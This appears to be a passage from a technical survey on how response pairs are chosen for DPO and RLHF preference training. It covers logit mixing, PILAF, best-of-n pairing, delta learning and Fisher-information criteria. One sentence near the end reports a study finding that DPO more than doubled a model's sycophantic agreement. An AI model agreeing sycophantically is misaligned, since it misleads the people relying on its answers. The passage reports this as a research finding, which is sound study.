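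$$\text{next-token probabilities} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_{\pi} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $h_\pi$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the two models. Setting $\lambda = 3/2$ tilts up and $\lambda = 1/2$ tilts down.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used this rule to try different KL weights without retraining. If $\pi$ is optimal for some reward at KL weight $\beta$, the exact mixture is optimal for the same reward at $\beta/\lambda$. The response tilted up therefore comes from roughly the policy that training with two-thirds of the KL weight would have produced, and the response tilted down comes from roughly the policy for twice the KL weight.

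The result is approximate because the rule normalises at every token and doesn't account for how the models differ on the text still to come. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the current policy and the reference policy both choose X or Y as the first token with equal probability. After X, they agree. After Y, the current policy splits 90 to 10 between two possible second tokens, and the reference policy splits 50 to 50. The exact mixture with $\lambda = 3/2$ starts with Y 56% of the time, but the token-by-token version does so 50% of the time.

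In practice the approximation seems good at moderate values of $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues compared mixed models with retrained ones on a summarisation task, with $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10, and found that the two generally performed similarly. In other tasks, the text became incoherent at values such as 5 or 10, far above the 3/2 used here. The main drawback is that running two models for each token doubles the time and memory needed for generation.

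### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, arrive at almost the same design from the requirement that each DPO step should move the policy in the direction that improves the true objective $J$ fastest. For a pair of responses, let $g = \nabla\hat r(y_1) - \nabla\hat r(y_2)$ be the change in the policy's parameters that most quickly widens the implicit gap. For a single prompt, the two directions are

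$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[(z^*-z)\,g\big], \qquad -\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\sigma(z^*)-\sigma(z))\,g\big].$$

If the pairs come from $\pi$ with an extra weight of $1/\sigma'(z)$, the two directions agree to first order. The weight splits as before, but now around $\pi$ instead of the uniform distribution. The two tilted policies are

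$$\pi^+ \propto \pi\,e^{\hat r} = \pi^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi\,e^{-\hat r} = \pi^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}.$$

In theory, the share of tilted pairs is $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$, where $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the averages of $e^{\hat r}$ and $e^{-\hat r}$ over the current policy's responses. The share is at least half, and if $\hat r$ is normally distributed, it is 73% for a standard deviation of 1 and 98% for a standard deviation of 2. The practical algorithm always uses half, because Feng and colleagues expect $e^{\hat r}$ to stay close to 1 when $\beta$ is small. That expectation is reasonable only if the implicit reward varies little between responses. The practical algorithm also uses logit mixing, with $\lambda = 1 + \beta$ and $\lambda = 1 - \beta$.

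A tilted pair takes four passes through a model for each token position, two for each response, while a plain pair takes two. When half the pairs are tilted and half are plain, PILAF averages three passes, 1.5 times as many as plain sampling. The number of labels stays the same, which matters more when people do the judging.

### What the PILAF theorems establish

The two directions agree reliably only when the implicit gaps are close to the true gaps. If the policy's implicit gap is 5 but the two responses are equally good, the weighted correction is 74 instead of 5. If the implicit gap is 0 but the true gap is 5, the correction is only 2. The bound on the error in the DPO direction contains the factor $1 + e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward. For $R = 5$, this factor is about 22,000.

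In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), a group that includes all three designers of Mix-P, prove a similar result for the loss itself. They warn that large rewards or a poor fit could slow training or make it diverge. When they scaled the rewards from 0.4 to 4 in experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, online DPO fell further behind two-stage RLHF, which trains a separate reward model first.

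Feng and colleagues also claim that, with enough labels, PILAF's parameter errors are smallest in the directions where $J$ is most sensitive, and that the shortfall in $J$ shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, for $d$ policy parameters and $n$ labels. Because the result is asymptotic and their model has 8 billion parameters, it gives no useful estimate of how many labels a real project needs. The theorem also doesn't establish the "optimal" in the paper's subtitle, because it gives an upper bound on PILAF's error without showing that other samplers do worse. Other things being equal, their formula for a general sampler favours responses of similar quality, whereas tilting widens the gap in quality.

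Both schemes assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that this is the only case in which DPO's final policy doesn't depend on the sampler, even with unlimited data. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three rates. A's fitted reward would be about 4.4 above C's if most labels compared A with B and B with C, but only about 2.2 above if most compared A with C. Tilted pairs give more weight to comparisons of A with C, so they change which policy training reaches as well as how fast.

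A better sampler also can't make up for a policy network too limited to represent $\pi^*$. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a case where two-stage RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent, but online DPO does not, even with PILAF's sampler.

### Experiments with PILAF

Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with $\beta = 0.1$, using prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge was a reward model that was given only two responses at a time. Tilting has no effect in the first round, when the current and reference policies are identical, so all methods started the comparison from the same partly trained model.

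They tested three settings. In one, the model wrote all its responses at the start of a round. In another, it wrote new ones at every training step. The third was like the second but started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. The table gives the final value of $J$, where higher is better:

| Pair | Responses each round | Responses each step | Overfitted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 | −7.93 |
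| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −13.37 | −6.77 | −7.28 |
| Current and reference policy, with XPO's bonus | −12.80 | −8.07 | −7.82 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 | −6.19 |

(Feng and colleagues print −8.96 instead of −8.07, but their reward and KL figures give −8.07.)

PILAF achieves the best objective value in all three settings. In the first, it reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through the round, a reported saving of over 40% in labels and computation. Most of its lead over plain pairs comes from staying closer to the reference policy. In the first setting, 1.02 points of the 1.38-point lead come from a smaller KL penalty and 0.36 from a higher reward. In the second, the higher reward contributes only 0.08 points of the 0.69-point lead.

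When training started from the overfitted policy, plain pairs ended at a KL divergence of 40, while PILAF ended at 26 and reached a higher reward. Feng and colleagues suggest that PILAF's exploration helps the policy escape a poor starting region.

These results are encouraging, but the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the final policies, and Feng and colleagues give no error bars. They didn't test Shi, Zhou and Du's sampler because it has more settings to tune. Shi, Zhou and Du report gains over plain pairs in their own language-model experiments. Both designs therefore have some support, but neither paper shows which tilt is better.

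### How strong the tilt should be

Both designs multiply $\pi$ by a power of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The power is ±1/2 in the design of Shi, Zhou and Du and ±$\beta$ in PILAF, so the two agree when $\beta = 1/2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a power of 1/2 multiplies probabilities by $e^{5\hat r}$, a far stronger tilt than the $e^{\hat r}$ in the derivation around $\pi$. A later paper by Shi, Song and colleagues adopts PILAF's exponents.

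The difference matters for rare responses. Take the earlier example in which a few unlucky labels put C's fitted reward 1 below those of A and B, with $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows how often each kind of pair would include C, with the KL weight at which each response's source would be optimal for the fitted reward:

| Pair | KL weights | Pairs that include C |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
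| PILAF's tilted pair | 0.09 and 0.11 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Tilted pair of Shi, Zhou and Du | 0.07 and 0.2 | 1 in 300 |
| Current and reference policy | 0.1 and infinite | 1 in 3 |

PILAF would barely help correct this mistake. The stronger tilt would help much more, though still far less than pairing with the reference policy.

Small changes at each token can add up to a large difference over a long response. If the implicit reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, PILAF's tilted responses differ by 2 in implicit reward on average, while the stronger tilt makes them differ by 10. At a gap of 10, the policy can already predict the outcome, so a label adds little information. A stronger tilt therefore reaches more rare responses but wastes more labels on such pairs.

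### What the tilt leaves unexplored

Neither design estimates how much the developers still don't know. A given reward function produces the same tilts whether it was fitted to ten labels or ten thousand. In the earlier two-feature example, the developers had 99 labels on citing sources and none on worked examples, and the fitted weight on worked examples was 0.

Tilting by $e^{\pm\hat r}$ raises the share of pairs that differ in citing sources from 18% to 45%. The share that differ in worked examples stays at 18%, because that feature has a fitted weight of zero and so doesn't affect the tilt. The extra comparisons therefore test the feature the developers already understand, whereas the uncertainty rule of Xiong and colleagues would select pairs that differ in worked examples.

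This matters for language models when labels are scarce and a good kind of response is rare, but not in the small model with exact gradients, where training already uses every comparison. Shi, Zhou and Du acknowledge that they neglect exploration and suggest extending the theory to linear rewards, where a small set of responses is enough if their features span all directions. But tilting alone doesn't ensure that the chosen responses form such a set.

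Opposite tilts can be combined with an uncertainty estimate. Double reversed Thompson sampling, one of the selection rules of Melikidze and colleagues, draws a plausible reward for each candidate from its confidence interval and picks the response with the highest draw. It then reverses the rewards and draws again to pick a likely worst response. A response with an uncertain reward can end up on either side of the pair. This is the randomised rule that did well alongside DeltaUCB, but it only selects among existing responses, so it can't produce a kind of response that the candidates lack.

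### Earlier designs as tilted pairs

Shi, Zhou and Du argue that their framework also explains several earlier pairing rules:

| Earlier design | Pair | Matching sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPO | Two from the reference policy | Uniform |
| Online DPO | Two from the current policy | Uniform |
| Hybrid GSHF | Current and reference policy | Tilted part of Mix-P |
| Online GSHF, as implemented | Best and worst of several samples | Tilted part of Mix-R |

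The first two rows match only when the reference or current policy replaces the uniform distribution. The rate of $0.588^T$ then no longer holds, because a response that this policy almost never generates gets almost no correction.

Hybrid GSHF's two policies can be written as opposite tilts of their geometric mean, $\sqrt{\pi\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. Multiplying the mean by $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/2}$ gives the current policy, and dividing by the same factor gives the reference policy. The tilt has the ideal strength only at $\beta = 1/2$, and Hybrid GSHF has no untilted pairs to supply the constant 2 in the weight. Shi, Zhou and Du link the missing pairs to the common practice of treating the judge's choice as certain, which amounts to assuming an infinite reward gap.

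The match for Online GSHF is even looser, because it requires treating the best of $K$ samples as a draw from $\pi\,e^{r/\beta}$ and the worst as a draw from $\pi\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Picking the best of eight can make a response at most eight times as likely, but with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, the exponential tilt changes the odds by a factor of 22,000. The match also covers only the shortcut Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments. The uncertainty rule in their theory has no counterpart in this framework.

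## Best against worst of n samples, and other variants of one policy

An easy way to get a second policy is to alter the current one. Xiong and colleagues suggest this in practice because neural networks have no formula for the uncertainty that the exploring policy should maximise. They keep only the theory's rough aim, that the second policy should differ from the first as much as possible while the KL divergence stays moderate. The second policy can be an earlier checkpoint, the current model sampled at a different temperature, or the current model with one response chosen from several samples.

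### Another checkpoint or another temperature

Developers already save checkpoints during training, so using an older version of the model requires no extra training. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 assistant project compared models from different points in the same training run. If PPO runs for two epochs, for example, one response can come from the model after the first epoch and the other from the model after the second. The labels then indicate whether the second epoch improved the responses.

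The pair resembles Li and Yan's successive policies without the bonus, so the two checkpoints differ only in what training happened to change. If both have learned to avoid response C, comparisons between their responses will rarely include it.

Meta's Llama 2 project also varied the temperature. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. A model that splits 90 to 10 between two tokens at temperature 1 splits about 96 to 4 at temperature 0.7 and 75 to 25 at temperature 2. Varying the temperature requires only one model in memory, and a high temperature can bring back responses that training has made rare. In the earlier example, a few unlucky labels put C's fitted reward 1 below the others, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the current policy writes C once in 44,000 responses. At temperature 2 it would write C about once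 in 300.

But a high temperature makes every unlikely token more common, including misspellings and nonsense. Suppose the current policy and the reference policy both favor a sensible continuation over a garbled one by a million to one. Temperature 2 cuts those odds to a thousand to one, and a long response offers hundreds of chances for such an error. Mixing the two models' logits would leave the odds at a million to one, because both models assign the garbled text the same low odds.

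### A precedent from search engines

Comparing a system with a slightly altered copy of itself is older than language models. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied search engines, where clicks can reveal which of two rankings a user prefers. A list of $d$ numbers, $w$, determines how the engine ranks documents. Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, repeats three steps:

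1. Pick a random direction $u$ of length 1.
2. Compare the current point $w$ with the altered point $w + \delta u$.
3. If the altered point wins, move $w$ to $w + \gamma u$. Otherwise leave it where it is.

The exploration step $\delta$ sets how different the two rankings are, and the exploitation step $\gamma$ sets how far one win moves the system. In a simulation on web search data with 367 features, the exact choice of $\delta$ mattered little. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the final ranking score stayed between 0.582 and 0.595 out of 1 as $\delta$ went from 0.5 to 3.

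Yue and Joachims count the shortfall of both rankings, since users see both. They prove that the total over $T$ comparisons grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall takes up to 16 times as many comparisons, and the number needed to reach a given average shortfall grows at most in proportion to $d^2$. The factor $d^2$ is about 135,000 for 367 features and $6\times10^{19}$ for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

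Later versions alter both sides of the comparison. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes a method by Zhao and King that compares $w + \delta u$ with $w - \delta u$ to make the estimated gradient less noisy. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (2022) uses the same kind of pair and moves $w$ after every comparison, whichever side wins. The best and worst of several samples also lie on opposite sides of the current policy. However, the search-engine methods choose directions at random, so over time they test every direction, whereas sorting samples with a reward model always selects the direction the model already scores higher.

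### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The result behaves like a draw from a better policy, without extra training. That policy's distance from the current one has a simple upper limit.

For any response, let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. For a plain draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower. The KL divergence between the two is

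$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.20 for $n = 8$. The true divergence is smaller if some responses tie. By symmetry, the same limit holds for the worst of $n$. (Dong and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which would give 1.82.)

The table adds the average difference in score for a policy whose scores follow a bell curve, in standard deviations:

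| Samples | KL from the current policy | Best against a plain draw | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.53 |

Eight samples give most of the contrast that sixteen would, with half the generation compute. Pairing the best with the worst doubles the reward gap while keeping the distribution of each response within 1.20 nats of KL divergence from the current policy. The main attraction of the design is that the model could plausibly write both responses, yet the difference between them is still large.

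However, selection can only choose among the responses the policy samples. In the example with the undervalued response C, eight draws include C about once in 5,500 prompts. When they do, C always enters the pair as the worst of the eight, because it has the lowest fitted reward. C therefore enters the pair four times as often as with two plain draws, but far less often than with the reference policy as partner, which samples C a third of the time. Pairing best-of-$n$ with a plain draw would do worse, because C would enter only as the plain draw.

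### The recipe in *RLHF Workflow*

Dong and colleagues combine temperature and selection. Their theoretical algorithm has an exploiting and an exploring policy, but the version they ran takes both responses from one set of samples:

1. Train the current policy with DPO on all pairs so far, for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$ and the supervised fine-tuned model as the fixed reference.
2. For each of 20,000 new prompts, draw half of the samples at temperature 1.0 and half at temperature 0.7.
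3. Score all samples with the reward model.
4. Record the best as the winner and the worst as the loser, and drop the pair if the two are identical.
5. Add the pairs to the dataset and repeat, for three rounds in all.

The number of samples per prompt is unclear. Dong and colleagues set $n = 8$ and describe the two policies as best-of-8 and worst-of-8, but they also write that each round generated 16 responses per prompt. They start each round's training from the previous round's model instead of the original one, which halved the training time with no loss in performance that they could see.

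The results were strong for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024. Besides the AlpacaEval 2 gain reported earlier, the iterative model scored 29.1 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, compared with 22.4 for offline DPO and 5.6 for the model before preference training. It scored about the same as offline DPO on tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding.

Xiong and colleagues earlier ran three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using best-of-8 sampling to explore. The model reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.17% on AlpacaEval 2, well ahead of offline DPO and of a method that only imitates the best of $n$ samples. A stronger reward model and a better set of prompts raised the win rate to 34.79%.

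Neither set of results isolates the effect of the pairing rule. Xiong and colleagues change the training method or the source of the labels along with the pairs. The ablations of Dong and colleagues change the reward model or add a length penalty, but always pair the best sample with the worst. They do show how much the scoring matters. With an older reward model, UltraRM-13B, the same recipe had a win rate of 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 31.3%, below offline DPO's 22.5%. With the length penalty, the win rate was 38.1% and responses were 42% shorter, though the Arena-Hard score fell to 22.1.

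### Does the guarantee carry over?

Dong and colleagues write that choosing the best and worst jointly maximises the difference between the two policies, "measured by the uncertainty", and has the same theoretical guarantee as their exploring policy. This would be roughly right if the rule chose, from all the surviving candidate policies, the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. The exploiting policy and the optimal policy are both among those candidates, so the chosen pair's comparison would be at least as uncertain as theirs, and the proof requires little else.

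The rule that they ran sorts responses by reward instead. In the linear model, there is a link between the two quantities. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights and $z$ the feature difference of a pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\|z\|_{V^{-1}} \;\ge\; \frac{|\langle\hat\theta, z\rangle|}{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top V\hat\theta}},$$

so a large fitted gap does guarantee some uncertainty. But the denominator grows as labels accumulate in the direction that the fitted reward favours. In the earlier two-feature example, with 99 labels on citing sources and a fitted weight of 2, the denominator is 20. A pair with a fitted gap of 2 is therefore sure to have an uncertainty of only 0.1, and a pair that differs just in its sources has exactly that.

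In that example, selection has the same limitation as opposite tilts. The best and worst of eight would differ in sources in 57% of pairs, up from 18% for two plain draws, but they would still differ in worked examples in only 18% of pairs.

Another problem is the distance between the policies. The uncertainty rule requires the exploring policy to move closer to the exploiting one as uncertainty shrinks, but best-of-8 sampling keeps them the same distance apart after a million labels as after a hundred, unless the samples become alike.

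Dong and colleagues also defend dropping identical pairs, arguing that the uncertainty in that direction is already small. Dropping them is sensible because comparing a response with itself gives no information. But identical samples show only that the policy has settled on an answer, which it may have done without evidence about the alternatives. If the policy always writes A, the prompt drops out of the new data even if no one has ever judged C.

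Choosing pairs for a large gap also differs in practice from choosing them for high uncertainty. When Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned models on response pairs from a pool of 30 language models, best-against-worst pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.111, random pairs by 0.046, and the most uncertain pairs by 0.016. Best-against-worst pairs may well make the better training set, but their advantage in this experiment can't come from finding the most uncertain comparisons.

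A more likely reason is that its labels are less noisy. If true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the ranking is accurate, a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the better response in about 93% of best-against-worst pairs from eight samples, compared with about 72% of random pairs.

### When the ranking model also supplies the label

In the theoretical algorithm, a judge compares the two responses after the policies have produced them. The practical recipe has no such step, because the reward model already determines the winner when it selects the best and worst responses.

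The developers learn nothing new about what people prefer from these comparisons, because the reward model ranks the new pairs and all the human information is in the labels that trained it. If those labels left the weight of worked examples anywhere between −3 and 3, a million more pairs ranked by the same model would not narrow that range. The uncertainty matrix $V$ would grow with each pair, but this would only reflect more confidence about the reward model's scores, which anyone could have computed directly.

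When the reward model ranks the undervalued response C worst of eight samples, a human judge could still prefer C to the top-ranked response, and a few such labels would correct the mistake. If the reward model provides the labels instead, it will rank C last every time, and DPO will make C even rarer.

Dong and colleagues' recipe is therefore online only if one treats the reward model as the ground truth. It is offline with respect to human preferences, like PPO with a fixed reward model.

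Training the policy on the reward model's scores is still useful. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same labels. This would explain why labels from a learned reward model worked nearly as well as new labels in their test of Hybrid GSHF. But they rank such labels below human feedback, because a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

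Repeating the transfer over several rounds helps even when the reward model never changes. The optimal policy for a reward can be very far from the starting model. Xiong and colleagues consider rejection sampling, which draws responses from one policy and accepts a subset that follows the distribution of another. If typical responses score 1 below the best possible response and $\beta = 0.1$, it accepts about one response in 22,000. Splitting the move into 11 steps raises the acceptance rate to more than 36% at each step. Each round of best-of-$n$ selection likewise starts from a policy that the previous round improved.

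Fixed labels also discard the size of the reward gap. If the reward model scores A 0.1 above B, A would win 52% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO trained on labels sampled at that rate would learn a small preference for A. The recipe labels A the winner every time, so the loss keeps falling as training pushes the two further apart. Pairing the best and worst samples limits this error. With a gap of 2.85, the better response would win 95% of comparisons, so always labeling it the winner causes less distortion.

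Developers could keep the selection step and restore the missing information by asking people to judge the chosen pairs. People would mostly confirm the reward model's ranking, but their disagreements with it would show where the model is wrong.

### What open recipes do now

The open recipes of 2025 and 2026 keep the strong contrast between winner and loser but mostly take the responses from models other than the one being trained. In Tülu 3, an open post-training project, several strong models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring response became the winner and a lower-scoring one the loser. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimated that this scoring cost about $10,000 and showed that a developer can do without it.

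One method pairs a response from a small model with one from an even smaller model of the same family and always labels the larger model's response the winner. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although the winning responses were no better than what it could already write. According to the delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses even when imitating the better one would make it worse.

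One of their experiments is close to the pairing rules here because the preferred response came from the model being trained. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to prefer the smaller model's responses instead lowered the score to 63.2. The gain is small, but it required no judge and no responses better than the model's own.

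Fixed winners can also push a model much too far. A model that wrote about six bold headings per response wrote 81 after it was trained to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes delta learning at scale. For the reasoning model, all 200,000 pairs used a response from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and a response from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. Further training the Olmo model to imitate the larger model's responses had made it worse, but training it to prefer them over the weaker model's responses still improved it.

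The chat model's data combine size-based pairs with pairs of responses from a pool of models, judged by GPT-4.1. At first the judged pairs brought no gain over older data, probably because nearly all the responses were good. The developers then made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst response as the loser. These two changes raised the benchmark average from 55.4 to 57.4. The average was 57.6 with size-based pairs alone and 60.4 with both kinds.

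*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. Such a model sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO made the model less accurate until the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between those parts.

Calling one model's response the winner every time has a cost that selection from a single policy mostly avoids. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a habit of style, such as bullet points, that one model shows with probability $p_c$ and the other with probability $p_r$. Someone who saw only this habit could guess the winner with accuracy

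$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, guessing from bullet points which model wrote a response is right 75% of the time, and more data doesn't change this. DPO can then lower its loss by learning the larger model's style instead of its quality.

Their experiments fit this account. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the original judged data, which came from many models, but lost 0.1 points on average with data from single pairs of models. Generating the data with more models gave better results for most of the models they trained, even without a judge. Melikidze and colleagues got more mixed results. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B produced their best DPO model but by far their worst reward model.

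The choice of data can also affect how sycophantic a model is. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training only on the size-based pairs led to a higher rate than training only on the judged pairs.

The best and worst of $n$ samples both come from the same policy. A trait that doesn't affect the reward model's score is therefore equally common among winners and losers and can't predict the label, though a trait that raises the score still can. Dong and colleagues found that score and length had an average correlation of 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own reward model, and training with UltraRM-13B produced longer responses.

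## Which comparisons say most about the optimal policy

Designers of pairing rules all want informative comparisons, but they use "informative" to mean three different things. Reward information is how much a label narrows down the whole reward function. Policy information is how much it narrows down which policy is optimal. The training signal is how much the label changes the model in the next update. A comparison can provide a lot of one and almost none of another, which explains much of the disagreement between the designs.

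### The information in one label

The usual measure of reward information is Fisher information, which determines how accurately many observations can estimate an unknown quantity. If each label carries Fisher information $I$, the standard error after $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$. When the first response wins with probability $p$, one label carries information $p(1-p)$ about the reward gap between the two responses. At a gap of 0, this is 0.25, its maximum, and 100 labels give a standard error of about 0.2. At a gap of 5, it is 0.0066, and 100 labels give a standard error of about 1.2.

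When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a label on one pair also helps to predict others. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information that one label carries about all the weights at once:

$$p(1-p)\,z z^\top, \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

For a single feature, this is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in that feature. The matrix $V$ of Xiong and colleagues sums the same squared differences but leaves out $p(1-p)$, so it gives a comparison with a nearly certain outcome as much weight as a close one.

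When one factor is large, the other is often small, because responses with very different features tend to have very different rewards. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Feng and colleagues derive the same product for DPO, with gradients of the implicit reward in place of features, and conclude that the best pairs have similar quality but very different gradients. In the two-feature example, pairs that differ only in worked examples meet both conditions.

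### The most informative gap

The trade-off is easiest to see when the developers know every response's reward except for a common factor that multiplies them all. This factor matters because doubling it changes the optimal policy exactly as halving $\beta$ would. The reward is then the only feature, so $z$ is the reward gap, and the information a label gives about the factor is $z^2p(1-p)$.

This is zero when the gap is 0, because two equally good responses stay equally good at any scale, and it approaches zero again when the gap is very large. Its maximum is 0.44, at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

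The table applies this to the average gap for each of three kinds of pair, assuming that rewards follow a bell curve and that the selection ranks responses correctly.

| Pair | Gap, standard deviation 1 | Information | Gap, standard deviation 3 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random draws | 1.13 | 0.24 | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| Best of 8 against a random draw | 1.42 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.25 |
| Best of 8 against worst of 8 | 2.85 | 0.42 | 8.5 | 0.015 |

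The best and worst of eight come close to the ideal gap when the standard deviation is 1, but they are by far the least informative pair when it is 3, because the judge then prefers the worse response only about once in 4,900 comparisons. Averaging over the full range of gaps, instead of using the typical one, narrows the difference to about 0.04 for the best and worst of eight against 0.23 for two random draws, but doesn't change the order.

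So no fixed number of samples is best. Developers can estimate the spread of rewards by having several raters judge the same random pairs. The raters would prefer the better response about 72% of the time if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and about 87% if it is 3.

### Learning the reward everywhere

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods that choose pairs purely for reward information. Some of these use only part of the Fisher information. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even, so it uses $p(1-p)$ but not the features. Another method spreads out the feature differences but does not use the predicted outcome. D-optimal design uses both. It picks the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, which shrinks the region of weights that still fit the labels.

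The experiments used reward models trained on responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, with labels from another reward model. In each round, each method chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates. The trained reward models were judged on how well they ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good their top choice was. They improved faster and more steadily with D-optimal design, applied to the reward model's last layer, than with the other methods, especially when batches were small.

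Two theoretical papers have the same goal. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) chooses the most uncertain pair across all prompts and responses, so that uncertainty falls quickly everywhere. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) guarantees that, after $T$ labels, the elliptical norm of the most uncertain candidate pair is at most about $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 100 features and 10,000 labels, the bound is about 0.1.

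That guarantee covers pairs of responses that no good policy would generate. Suppose a prompt has three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, two with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, and let $\beta = 0.1$. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high for one of the good responses, the policy generates it 95% of the time instead of half the time, and the objective falls by 0.05. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high for the poor response, the objective falls by only 0.0001, because the policy almost never generates that response. Collecting labels to make the reward equally accurate on all three responses would waste some of them on an error that lowers the objective 500 times less.

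### Which errors cost the policy anything

A result from reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, identifies the errors that matter. Let $\hat r$ be the fitted reward and $\pi$ its optimal policy. For a single prompt,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim\pi^*,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(y^*) - r(y)\big) - \big(\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(y)\big)\Big].$$

The current policy's shortfall relative to the optimal policy is at most the average error in the estimated reward gap on pairs with one response from each. Errors on responses that neither policy generates don't affect this bound.

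The proof follows the same steps as the proof of Xiong and colleagues' KL limit. The shortfall equals the average error minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, and dropping the KL term gives the inequality.

Shi, Song and colleagues use a coarser version, which replaces the average with the largest error on any pair of responses. The average version shows that learning the reward everywhere is unnecessary, although the coarser version alone would justify it.

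The lemma also has a useful converse. Since the shortfall equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, the right-hand side is exactly

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi).$$

This is positive whenever the current policy is not optimal. The fitted reward then underrates the optimal policy's responses, on average, relative to the current policy's. Enough labels on pairs with one response from each policy would expose any mistake that affects the policy. Pairs drawn only from the current policy don't guarantee this. If that policy always writes A, for example, no pair will include C, so the labels can't show that C is better.

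The developers can sample the current policy but not the optimal one, so the natural substitute is to pair an exploiting response with a plausible guess at what the optimal policy would produce. The labels then either show that the guess is better, which improves the policy, or rule it out, which leaves fewer candidates. Pairing with a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor would neither improve the policy nor narrow the candidates.

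An earlier paper, *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reaches a similar conclusion about learning rewards from feedback. In its example, a food-collecting robot has two plausibly optimal plans. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to learn only about the apple and the corn, where the plans differ.

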